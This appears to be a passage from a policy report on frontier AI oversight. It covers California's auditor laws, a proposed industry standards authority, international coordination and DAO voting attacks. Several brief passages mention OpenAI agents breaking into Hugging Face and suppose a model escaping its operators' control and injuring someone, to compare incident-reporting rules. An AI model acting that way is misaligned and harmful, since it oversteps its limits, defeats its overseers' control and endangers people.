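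A verification organisation may accept payment at a reasonable market rate from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may remove sensitive information from the report, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

The law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but does not settle the case. This protects victims better than the original presumption did, since a weak certificate cannot shift the burden of proof onto them, but it gives developers much less reason to volunteer.

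Assembly Bill 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct "covered" AI audits, which SB 813 defines as audits of internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". A voluntary audit that goes beyond legal requirements may therefore fall outside the final definition.

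Members of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must not retaliate against whistleblowers or seek a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version instead bars relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, which is broader but easier to dispute.

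According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing on a draft of AB 1405 that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. The Chamber argued that a registry without such standards would produce audits of uneven quality and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts on which businesses depend. The comparison also supports the Chamber's objection, because accountants have agreed standards to audit against and AI auditors mostly do not. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by setting up working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to identify standards.

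The registry could also be expensive for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that a 2025 draft would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover that whole cost and 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000. Licensed accountants and accounting firms can avoid some of the law's reporting and independence requirements because their own state board already regulates them. This could help established accounting firms win much of the business.

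### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. He wanted the new body to have substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for expert staff and computing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

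Most other known details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They said the companies tentatively planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body was still a plan in early December.

The sources in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) said the authority would write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, set qualifications for auditors and support outside organisations that test models before release. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lacked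 the resources to test models thoroughly.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which also relies on The Information's sources, gives the fullest account of why they did not get it. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. As recently as July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had forecast that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA.

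The table compares Hadfield and Clark's proposal with California's legislation and the reported plan for the authority.

| | Regulatory market | SB 813, original version | California's laws as signed | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as safe enough | Government | Private certifiers, within the attorney general's minimum requirements | Nobody; the state sets criteria for auditors, not for AI models | The authority |
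| What makes developers take part | A legal duty | An advantage in court | Little, since hiring a verifier is voluntary | Undecided |
| Who oversees the private body | Government | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Nobody outside the industry |

Timing is a problem for all these efforts, because the first auditors will start work before anyone has agreed on who is qualified. The White House accord's signatories are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The authority may not exist by then, and California's criteria may come one year after that date and its registry two years after.

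### Tests from finance

The planned AI authority would copy FINRA's industry-run structure but leave out its government supervisor. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can push for stronger rules if FINRA's members prefer weak ones, and can hear complaints from companies that feel excluded. The AI authority would need other ways to do both.

INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, backed by a federal regulator, seem to have worked better than chemical companies' self-assessments under Responsible Care, which suggests that self-regulation works better with a supervisor. The planned authority would have better checks than Responsible Care if independent testers examined its members' models, but it would still resemble Responsible Care if nobody could make members act on the results.

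Credit-rating agencies are a warning about private assessors paid by those they assess. Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, these agencies rated the riskiness of debt and took fees from the institutions that issued it. Bova and colleagues, drawing on Clark and Hadfield's earlier work, compare the agencies to complacent AI regulators that fail to notice new risks. Regulators could miss new risks even without a conflict of interest, because old methods may not detect them, so it's unclear from the agencies' example alone how much of the trouble came from who paid them. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is better evidence that how auditors are paid affects their honesty.

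SB 813 bans payment by results, which removes the crudest form of this conflict, but auditors still want repeat business. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 1 unit a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for nine more years. If a critical report creates a 50% chance of losing the contract, issuing it costs the auditor 4.5 units on average, even though the fee for each audit is fixed. The state could reduce this cost by assigning auditors or limiting how long a developer can keep the same one. SB 813 requires neither, although the agency could consider such measures when it writes its criteria on independence.

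### Speed and expertise against capture

Supporters of private regulation argue that a public agency cannot match AI companies' pay or computing power and that its rules would be out of date before they took effect. The Standards Authority could begin work within months, whereas California has given its agency until 2028 just to write criteria. Australia announced a public regulator on 10 November 2026, with mandatory independent evaluation and "significant penalties". But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government published no draft law, start date or definition of the models covered.

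Opponents reply that speed is no benefit if the companies use it to write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says he accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Cohere competes with these laboratories, which gives Gomez a motive to criticise them but also puts him in a good position to notice rules that would shut his company out.

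The reported candidates for the authority's posts show how hard it would be to keep the overseers separate from the companies. One possible scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic. Another, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 reports that the working group had not yet approached some of the people on its lists. The best defence of such choices is that few people understand frontier models well, and most of those who do have worked with the companies. The authority could still have these experts advise on tests, while people without ties to the companies decide whether a company has passed.

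A market with several regulators encourages forum shopping, in which developers choose the regulator with the most favourable rules. Suppose each regulator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer that can apply to five in turn, without revealing earlier refusals, has a 41% chance of getting the model approved (1 − 0.9⁵). Supporters of regulatory markets can answer that a shared record of refusals would prevent this, and that the government could revoke the licences of regulators that approve what others reject. A single industry authority would have less of this problem because it would set one standard for everyone, but its members could still choose the most lenient auditor that met its qualifications, or leave the authority.

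Nobody has set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Supporters can reply that an industry standard gains force when others adopt it. For example, an insurer could demand certification before offering cover, or a government could do so before buying a model. Some company representatives also still hope for a later relationship with the US government, which could provide the missing supervision. But the companies would be able to shape the rules before that supervision began.

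Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators could also enforce voluntary safety pacts between developers, because a company that broke its promise would be more likely to get caught. This would provide the outside judge that an assurance contract needs. Such a pact would still raise the competition law questions described earlier. Its members would also have no reason to consider the harm they cause to everyone else, so government targets would have to cover it.

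**Barriers to smaller developers.** A $2 million assessment would cost 0.02% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $10 million. Such fixed costs could protect the companies that designed the assessment from smaller competitors. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who may struggle to take part in setting the standards.

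The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. This would spare small developers the early costs, and a capability threshold is fairer than one based on company size. But the excluded developers could later face rules they had no part in writing. And if the standards took too long to cover a strong open-weight model, its developer could publish the weights before anyone had assessed the model.

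The authority could charge companies fees in proportion to their revenue and give smaller developers seats on the committees that write its standards. The largest companies would then supply most of its budget, so it would need long-term funding commitments to keep them from threatening to withdraw their money after an unfavourable decision.

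## Many governments with overlapping rules

Developers that join an industry standards body must still obey the law, and frontier developers face different laws from the European Union, California, New York and the US federal government. No world regulator decides which rule prevails when these laws differ. Governments can still bring their rules closer together, and most ways of doing so need no treaty.

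### How separate governments coordinate

The easiest way for governments to align their rules is to copy each other's laws. This is fast, but it also copies the gaps in those laws. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's Senate Bill 53. A developer can therefore reuse much of its California paperwork in New York.

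Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rules but accepts another's checks. The United States and the European Union (EU) accept each other's inspections of most medicine factories, so neither has to repeat the other's visits. California's Senate Bill 53 allows a one-sided version, in which a developer can meet the state's duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that California has designated as equivalent. If five governments each require a four-week test, full recognition would cut a developer's total testing time from 20 weeks to four. But developers would then take the test wherever it was easiest, so governments need to trust one another's testers first.

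Common standards and joint testing can build that trust. Two institutes may reach different verdicts on the same model if they give it different tools or a different number of attempts. If they test it together, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, they can find out whether they disagree about the model itself or only about how to test it.

A large market can also make its rule the default elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Say a developer earns 25 in one market, and following that market's safety rule everywhere would cost 10. Following it only in that market would cost 6, plus 8 to maintain a second version of the product. The developer follows the rule everywhere, because 10 is less than 14. If a second version cost only 2, the developer would keep two versions, and customers elsewhere would gain nothing from the rule. If the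 developer earned only 5 in that market, it would leave.

Safety tests during training are the most likely to spread this way, because the same trained model usually serves every country. Limits on particular features spread less easily, since a company can switch features off by location. Companies also sometimes keep products out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld new image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

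### One central body or many

None of these methods gives anyone authority over all the governments involved. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other international regimes to ask whether AI needs a body with such authority. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) governs most world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

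| Consideration | Historical case | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules | One body |
| Efficiency | Overlapping environmental agreements make countries pay for separate meetings, reports and secretariats | One body |
| Speed | In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree tariff cuts; 125 parties needed 91 months for the round that began in 1986 | Many bodies |
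| Brittleness | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own rule-making in the 1990s | Many bodies |
| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and it later left anyway | Many bodies |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to friendlier venues over poorer countries' protests, but campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and won a ban | Depends on who moves, and why |
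| Coordination | Separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades | Depends on design |

Their best example of the problems that can arise without a central authority concerns hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to use them because they spare the ozone layer, while other treaties tried to limit warming. No body had the authority to resolve the conflict, and governments did not agree to phase the gases down until 2016.

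The same authority is also an argument against a central body, because a company that wants weaker rules has only one institution to lobby, and that institution's mistakes affect everyone. Many separate bodies would fail as badly only if they all failed at once. But Cihon and colleagues also point out that powerful actors can send people to every forum while small ones cannot, so having many bodies does not reliably protect against capture. They conclude that the details matter more than whether governance is centralised, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better efforts.

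They expected AI governance to remain fragmented for the time being, and it has. Later events support much of what they wrote about breadth and depth. At a New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and China both backed a declaration that critics called too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). When other governments called for mandatory testing that September, neither country signed. But vague wording does not guarantee wide support. The United States and Britain did not sign the general principles of a Paris summit in February 2025, as CNA's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported.

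The record on speed is harder to interpret. The September statement appeared ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas the EU took more than five years from its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021 to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. This fits the expectation that small, informal groups of like-minded governments move faster, but the statement was also quick because it imposed no obligations, and a central body could have issued a similar text just as fast. The warnings about brittleness are untested because nobody has created a central AI body.

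### Whom the present rules bind

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who is outside it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Developers that avoid the EU market | The European Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large frontier developers within their scope | Smaller developers, and most other states | State authorities |
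| Federal order against state AI laws | Federal agencies | Congress, which has not delegated this power | Federal lawyers and grant-making agencies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nobody | China | Nobody |
| September 2026 statement | Nobody | The United States and China | Nobody |
| November 2026 Paris call | Nobody, in law | The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta | National authorities, where they already have the power |
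| US–China dialogue | Nobody, in law | All other governments | Nobody |

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

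California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on the safety frameworks that developers publish. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois requires audits, which Senate Bill 53 does not. California's newer laws on verifiers and auditors let developers decide whether to hire a verifier, so Illinois may do more to create demand for AI auditors.

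The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, cites an executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to consider withholding some grants from states that have them. But a president cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one (this is called pre-emption), and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

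The dispute over federal pre-emption of state AI laws is the centralisation debate within one country. Supporters want to spare developers from following up to 50 sets of rules. Opponents fear that a weak federal law, or a promise of one, would replace existing state duties. Illinois could keep its audit duty if Congress set minimum rules for every state (a floor), but would lose it if Congress barred states from going further than federal law (a ceiling).

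On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new institution that would set standards, verify compliance and bring countries together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees at the time. The statement does not create the institution or specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

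Companies signed the next text, the Paris call, alongside governments on 9 November. This partly answered an objection in Just Security, an online law journal, that international organisations are poorly suited to dealing with private companies, which now control most of the technology. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details.

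The promises contain several loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", consistent with their existing arrangements. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports. The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), appeared a day later and lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to the areas that need urgent results. Canada described its list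 as still changing, which may explain the differences, but a text with no agreed official version would be hard to enforce even if someone were responsible for enforcing it.

**The US–China dialogue.** On 20 September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Axios reported that on 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The dialogue includes the two countries missing from the September statement and the Paris call, but it leaves out everyone else an accident could harm.

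### One model and its regulators

A hypothetical Californian developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it worldwide in February 2027.

1. **Training.** The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations. California also expects regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally.
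2. **Preparation for release.** The EU requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California requires a public report on the model no later than the release, and New York has similar disclosure rules. Illinois's audit duty applies if the developer falls within that law.
3. **Voluntary checks.** If the developer signed the White House accord, it has promised to hire an external auditor. It may also let the American and British institutes test the model.
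4. **Release and use.** The developer must watch for serious incidents and report them to several authorities, each with its own definitions and deadlines.

One good set of tests could supply most of the evidence for the first three steps, although the developer would have to present that evidence differently to each authority. The rules differ more at the fourth step. Suppose the model escapes its operators' control and seriously injures someone, and the developer finds out on 1 March, when the danger has passed. New York requires a report within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is still an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice also allows 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These duties overlap but don't conflict, because the developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting to each authority within 72 hours.

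If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU's code calls for a report within five days. Under California's Senate Bill 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A company based in California might therefore report a theft to Brussels but not to California. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have met California's definition either.

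Penalties differ even more. The maximum EU fine for this developer would be €600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. If the two sets of rules favoured different choices, the developer's lawyers would probably give priority to the EU's. If the Commission asked for details of a cyber test that the US government had classified, the developer could not obey both.

### Gaps, duplicated work and weaker rules

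Overlap can also close gaps. The EU's Act mainly concerns models that developers offer on the European market, whereas California also asks companies about models they use only internally, such as those involved in the July incidents. Each authority can therefore notice things the other would miss. They benefit only if they share what they learn, and neither law provides for regularly sending its reports to the other authority.

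This protection comes with duplicated work. The Paris text lists five earlier processes that it builds on, including a G7 initiative, the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting. A large company or a rich government can send staff to all of them. Cihon and colleagues expected the cost of doing so to exclude many civil society groups, and separate bodies to compete for the same few machine learning experts.

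Governments may also weaken their rules to attract business. Just Security says most governments worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the EU has shifted from safety towards "competitiveness", partly because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash, and that Britain has focused on attracting US investment instead of passing the AI law it promised. American states, however, have tightened their rules. New York followed California, and Illinois added an audit requirement, despite federal threats to sue. A state may be able to do this because developers are unlikely to give up all their customers there, whereas a country competing for new data centres and laboratories has more to lose.

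### When everyone is responsible

When several authorities have the power to investigate, each may wait for another to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose investigating lowers an agency's payoff by 2, and every agency gains 10 if at least one investigates. A lone agency would always investigate, since it would end up 8 ahead.

With more than one agency, each can investigate and get a guaranteed 8, or wait and get 10 if another agency investigates and 0 if none does. In the equilibrium where all agencies behave alike, the two options are worth the same on average, so the chance that at least one other agency investigates must be 80%. With two agencies, each therefore investigates 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 0.2², or 4%. With five, each investigates only 33% of the time, and the chance that none does rises to 13%. The simplest remedy is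 to agree in advance which agency leads, which makes an investigation certain, as it is with a single agency.

A large survey found that experts do have views about who should be responsible for AI risks, so a lack of such views is not the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on their responsibility for and vulnerability to each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible or extremely vulnerable).

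| Kind of actor | Typical responsibility | Typical vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | Varies by risk |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 2–3 | 4–5 |

The experts therefore assigned most of the responsibility to developers and public authorities but considered vulnerability widespread. Saeri and colleagues note that the same separation between responsibility and vulnerability exists in aviation and medicine, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on those responsible. They describe comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

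However, the study put all governments, regulators and standards bodies into one category, so it cannot show whether the experts would have wanted Brussels, Washington or Sacramento to act first. Overlapping rules leave that question open. A regulator could agree that public authorities are primarily responsible and still expect another authority to deal with the case.

On average, the experts put the chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years at about 17% if current practices continued, and at 7% if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. These figures are based on personal judgements, and the study did not specify the efforts, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

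### Whether partial coordination is worth the trouble

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international coordination on many aspects of AI is now "close to impossible". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to restrict them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. The UN cannot compel either country, and smaller countries depend on both for technology. Just Security similarly argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

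According to the Chatham House paper, governments may cooperate only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–8 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. These examples show that crises can produce agreements, but not how often they do. The paper treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

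The incidents of July 2026, four months after the paper appeared, were a small test of its argument. Within four months of the incidents, governments had produced the September statement, the Paris call and a US–China channel for incidents, but no binding agreement. Either the incidents were too minor to overcome the deadlock, or crises are less effective than the paper suggests. Waiting for a bigger crisis is also a poor plan for dangers that leave no chance to improve the rules afterwards.

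Partial coordination can be useful in the meantime, for three reasons. First, the EU's law already applies to American developers without the US government's consent, because those developers want European customers. It could apply to Chinese developers in the same way, although fines are harder to collect from a company with few assets in Europe. Second, governments that share test methods and warnings benefit whether or not others join. Third, the Chatham House paper finds that responses to a crisis work best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, grew out of a forum that finance ministries and central banks had set up in 1999.

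None of this makes up for a missing participant when the weakest safeguards determine the danger. Like the nine careful developers in the earlier example, a group of careful governments can do little about a careless developer beyond their reach. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, so the disagreement is mainly about where to direct scarce diplomatic effort. They recommend drafting agreements now for use in a crisis, giving national AI institutes formal emergency powers and opening private channels between rival governments. The US–China incident channel could become such a channel if the two governments agree on what to report and to whom.

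## Rules carried out by software and token votes

Rival companies or governments that make an agreement may not trust anyone to carry it out. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) tries to have software do it instead. It keeps its funds and rules on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single owner can alter it. The rules are smart contracts, programs that can hold money and that run exactly as written. People who own the DAO's tokens vote on spending and on changes to the rules. Most DAOs run financial services such as lending, but some researchers want to use them, or the software behind them, to govern AI.

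### How a DAO decides

Anyone can usually buy tokens, and each token normally carries one vote. If a DAO is considering paying $1 million for a security review, the decision typically goes through five steps:

1. A holder with enough tokens submits a proposal, including the code that would make the payment. The minimum holding discourages spam.
2. A waiting period gives other holders time to read the proposal and organise.
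3. Holders vote, usually for several days. The proposal needs a majority and a quorum, which is a minimum number of votes.
4. A second delay gives anyone who dislikes the result time to withdraw their money.
5. Anyone can then trigger the contract, which checks the count and makes the payment. No treasurer can refuse.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Of these, 24 vote on the blockchain itself, and nine of those have no delay before execution. The other 24 vote on an outside website, which is free to use, and then rely on trusted people to carry out the result. According to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), most DAOs now vote this way because voting on the blockchain is expensive. Many DAOs therefore depend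 on a small group that could ignore a vote.

### What the software can and cannot enforce

A smart contract could run part of an assurance contract between AI developers. Five developers might each deposit $100 million, on the condition that they get it back unless at least four of them join by a deadline. The software can count the deposits and return them on time, so no member has to trust another to hold the money.

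The software can use only data recorded on the blockchain, so it cannot check whether a developer has slowed its training. Someone has to report what happens in the data centre, and the members have to trust that person. Some DAOs handle a similar problem by letting anyone report the result of an outside vote and back the report with a deposit. If somebody challenges the report, token holders from another project decide who is right, and the loser forfeits their deposit. This works for a vote count that anyone can look up, but it would work badly for a secret training run because the judges would have no access to the evidence.

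Smart contracts also run as written in cases that their programmers did not foresee. In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO raised about $150 million on Ethereum. In June an attacker used a program to withdraw the same money repeatedly, which the fund's code allowed because it sent each withdrawal before updating the member's balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, or roughly a third of the fund.

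The code also prevented the attacker from spending the stolen money for several weeks. In July most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the network's software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could recover it. A minority refused to override the code and continued the old record as a separate network, Ethereum Classic. People had to make the final decision without an agreed procedure.

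### The price of a majority

Even a DAO with faultless code can lose its money if someone buys enough votes. Suppose a DAO has issued 100 million tokens worth $2 each, and holders normally vote with only 5% of them. An attacker with just over 5 million tokens, worth about $10 million, can outvote the usual voters. If the treasury holds $80 million and the attacker passes a proposal to take all of it, the attacker gains about $70 million even if the tokens become worthless.

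Buying that many tokens would raise their price, but the attack would stay profitable up to an average price of almost $16 each. At $2 a token, turnout would have to reach 40% for a majority to cost as much as the treasury was worth. Borrowing the tokens can be much cheaper. At 10% annual interest, borrowing $10 million of tokens for ten days costs about $27,000, and the lender bears any fall in their value.

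A flash loan is cheaper still, because the borrower takes and repays it within a single blockchain transaction and needs no collateral. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes how attackers use such loans to briefly gain voting power and pass destructive proposals. In April 2022 someone did this to Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Beanstalk's emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately once it was a day old. The attacker submitted a proposal, waited a day, borrowed about $1 billion, won the vote, emptied the project's funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

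A slower attack succeeded against Compound, a lending DAO, in July 2024. Pahari and colleagues traced tokens to 29 wallets (blockchain accounts) that had acquired them over the previous four months. The attackers lost two votes, and fewer opponents turned out each time. In the third vote, the attackers cast 82% of their total in the last 34 minutes and won by fewer than 50,000 votes. Their 682,191 votes amounted to less than 7% of all Compound tokens.

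### Defences and their side effects

Compound had three weaknesses. New tokens carried votes immediately, the vote closed at a fixed time, and nobody could veto the result. Seven of the 48 DAOs in the study had all three. The table lists the main defences, with examples from that study and from a second one by the same team, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026).

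| Defence | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before execution | People can spot a bad proposal or withdraw their money | Urgent repairs have to wait too |
| Counting only tokens held before the proposal | A flash loan arrives too late to carry votes | Patient attackers can buy early |
| Extending the vote if the quorum arrives late | Opponents can answer a last-minute surprise | Decisions take longer |
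| Staking, which locks up tokens before they can vote | Attackers are stuck with tokens that their attack makes less valuable | Holders who want to stay free to sell use intermediaries, one of which controls 53% of the votes in the DAO Curve |
| Veto | Trusted people can cancel a malicious proposal | They can cancel any other proposal as well |
| Delegation, which lets holders lend their votes | Better-informed people can vote for those who would not | Votes collect in fewer hands |

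None of the DAOs that required staking had suffered an attack by someone buying tokens. Vetoes also have a fairly good record. Of ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote, five failed, each because a trusted party vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. But at Yuan Finance the person with the veto did not use it, and the attack succeeded. A veto also removes part of a DAO's appeal, because members again have to trust a central body.

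*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that delegation raises turnout in theory but often makes inequality worse in practice. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates' share of the vote is 19.5 percentage points larger than that of the ten largest direct voters. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference is negligible.

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the influence of wealthy holders by making each holder's votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, which is only 100 times as many as someone with one token. But a wealthy holder can get around this by dividing their tokens among many wallets and pretending to be many people, which is called a Sybil attack.

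Fees for creating wallets do not solve the problem. Suppose each wallet costs c tokens to set up, and an attacker with a tokens puts w into each one. The attacker can afford a/(w + c) wallets and gets a√w/(w + c) votes, which reaches a maximum of a/(2√c) when w equals c. If each wallet costs one token, an attacker with 10,000 tokens can create 5,000 wallets and get 5,000 votes instead of 100. Doubling the tokens doubles the votes, just as under one token, one vote. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) analyses attacks of this kind on quadratic voting and similar rules.

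Quadratic voting needs proof that each voter is a different person, so somebody has to check identities. That brings back a central body and puts off voters. At Goldfinch, a lending DAO that checks identities, only about 0.4% of tokens were registered to vote.

### Who holds the votes

In September 2025, the date of the most recent measurements, ten holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs. In the 36 that required registration, an average of 21% of eligible tokens were registered (Pahari and colleagues exclude tokens that are still locked or held by the DAO itself). Many of the unregistered tokens were held by exchanges, where customers keep tokens as investments and usually cannot vote with them.

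Older studies point the same way:

- *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average turnout of about 6.3% in DAOs, against 70–80% in traditional corporations. It also cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which founders, developers and other insiders could, on average, decide votes by themselves in 7.5% of cases.
- *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024) found power spread more evenly in DAOs devoted to social causes than in those devoted to investment or infrastructure.
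- *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that in half the DAOs it covered, three or fewer addresses held a majority of the voting power.
- *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) calculated that eight delegates could decide any vote at Compound.

These studies used different samples and measures, so they do not show a trend. Addresses also do not correspond exactly to people, since one person may control several and an exchange may hold tokens for thousands. Still, the 5% turnout in the attack example is realistic, and the $10 million price may be too high, because if ten holders already have a majority, they can take over a DAO by agreeing among themselves, without buying any tokens.

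### Blockchain proposals for AI

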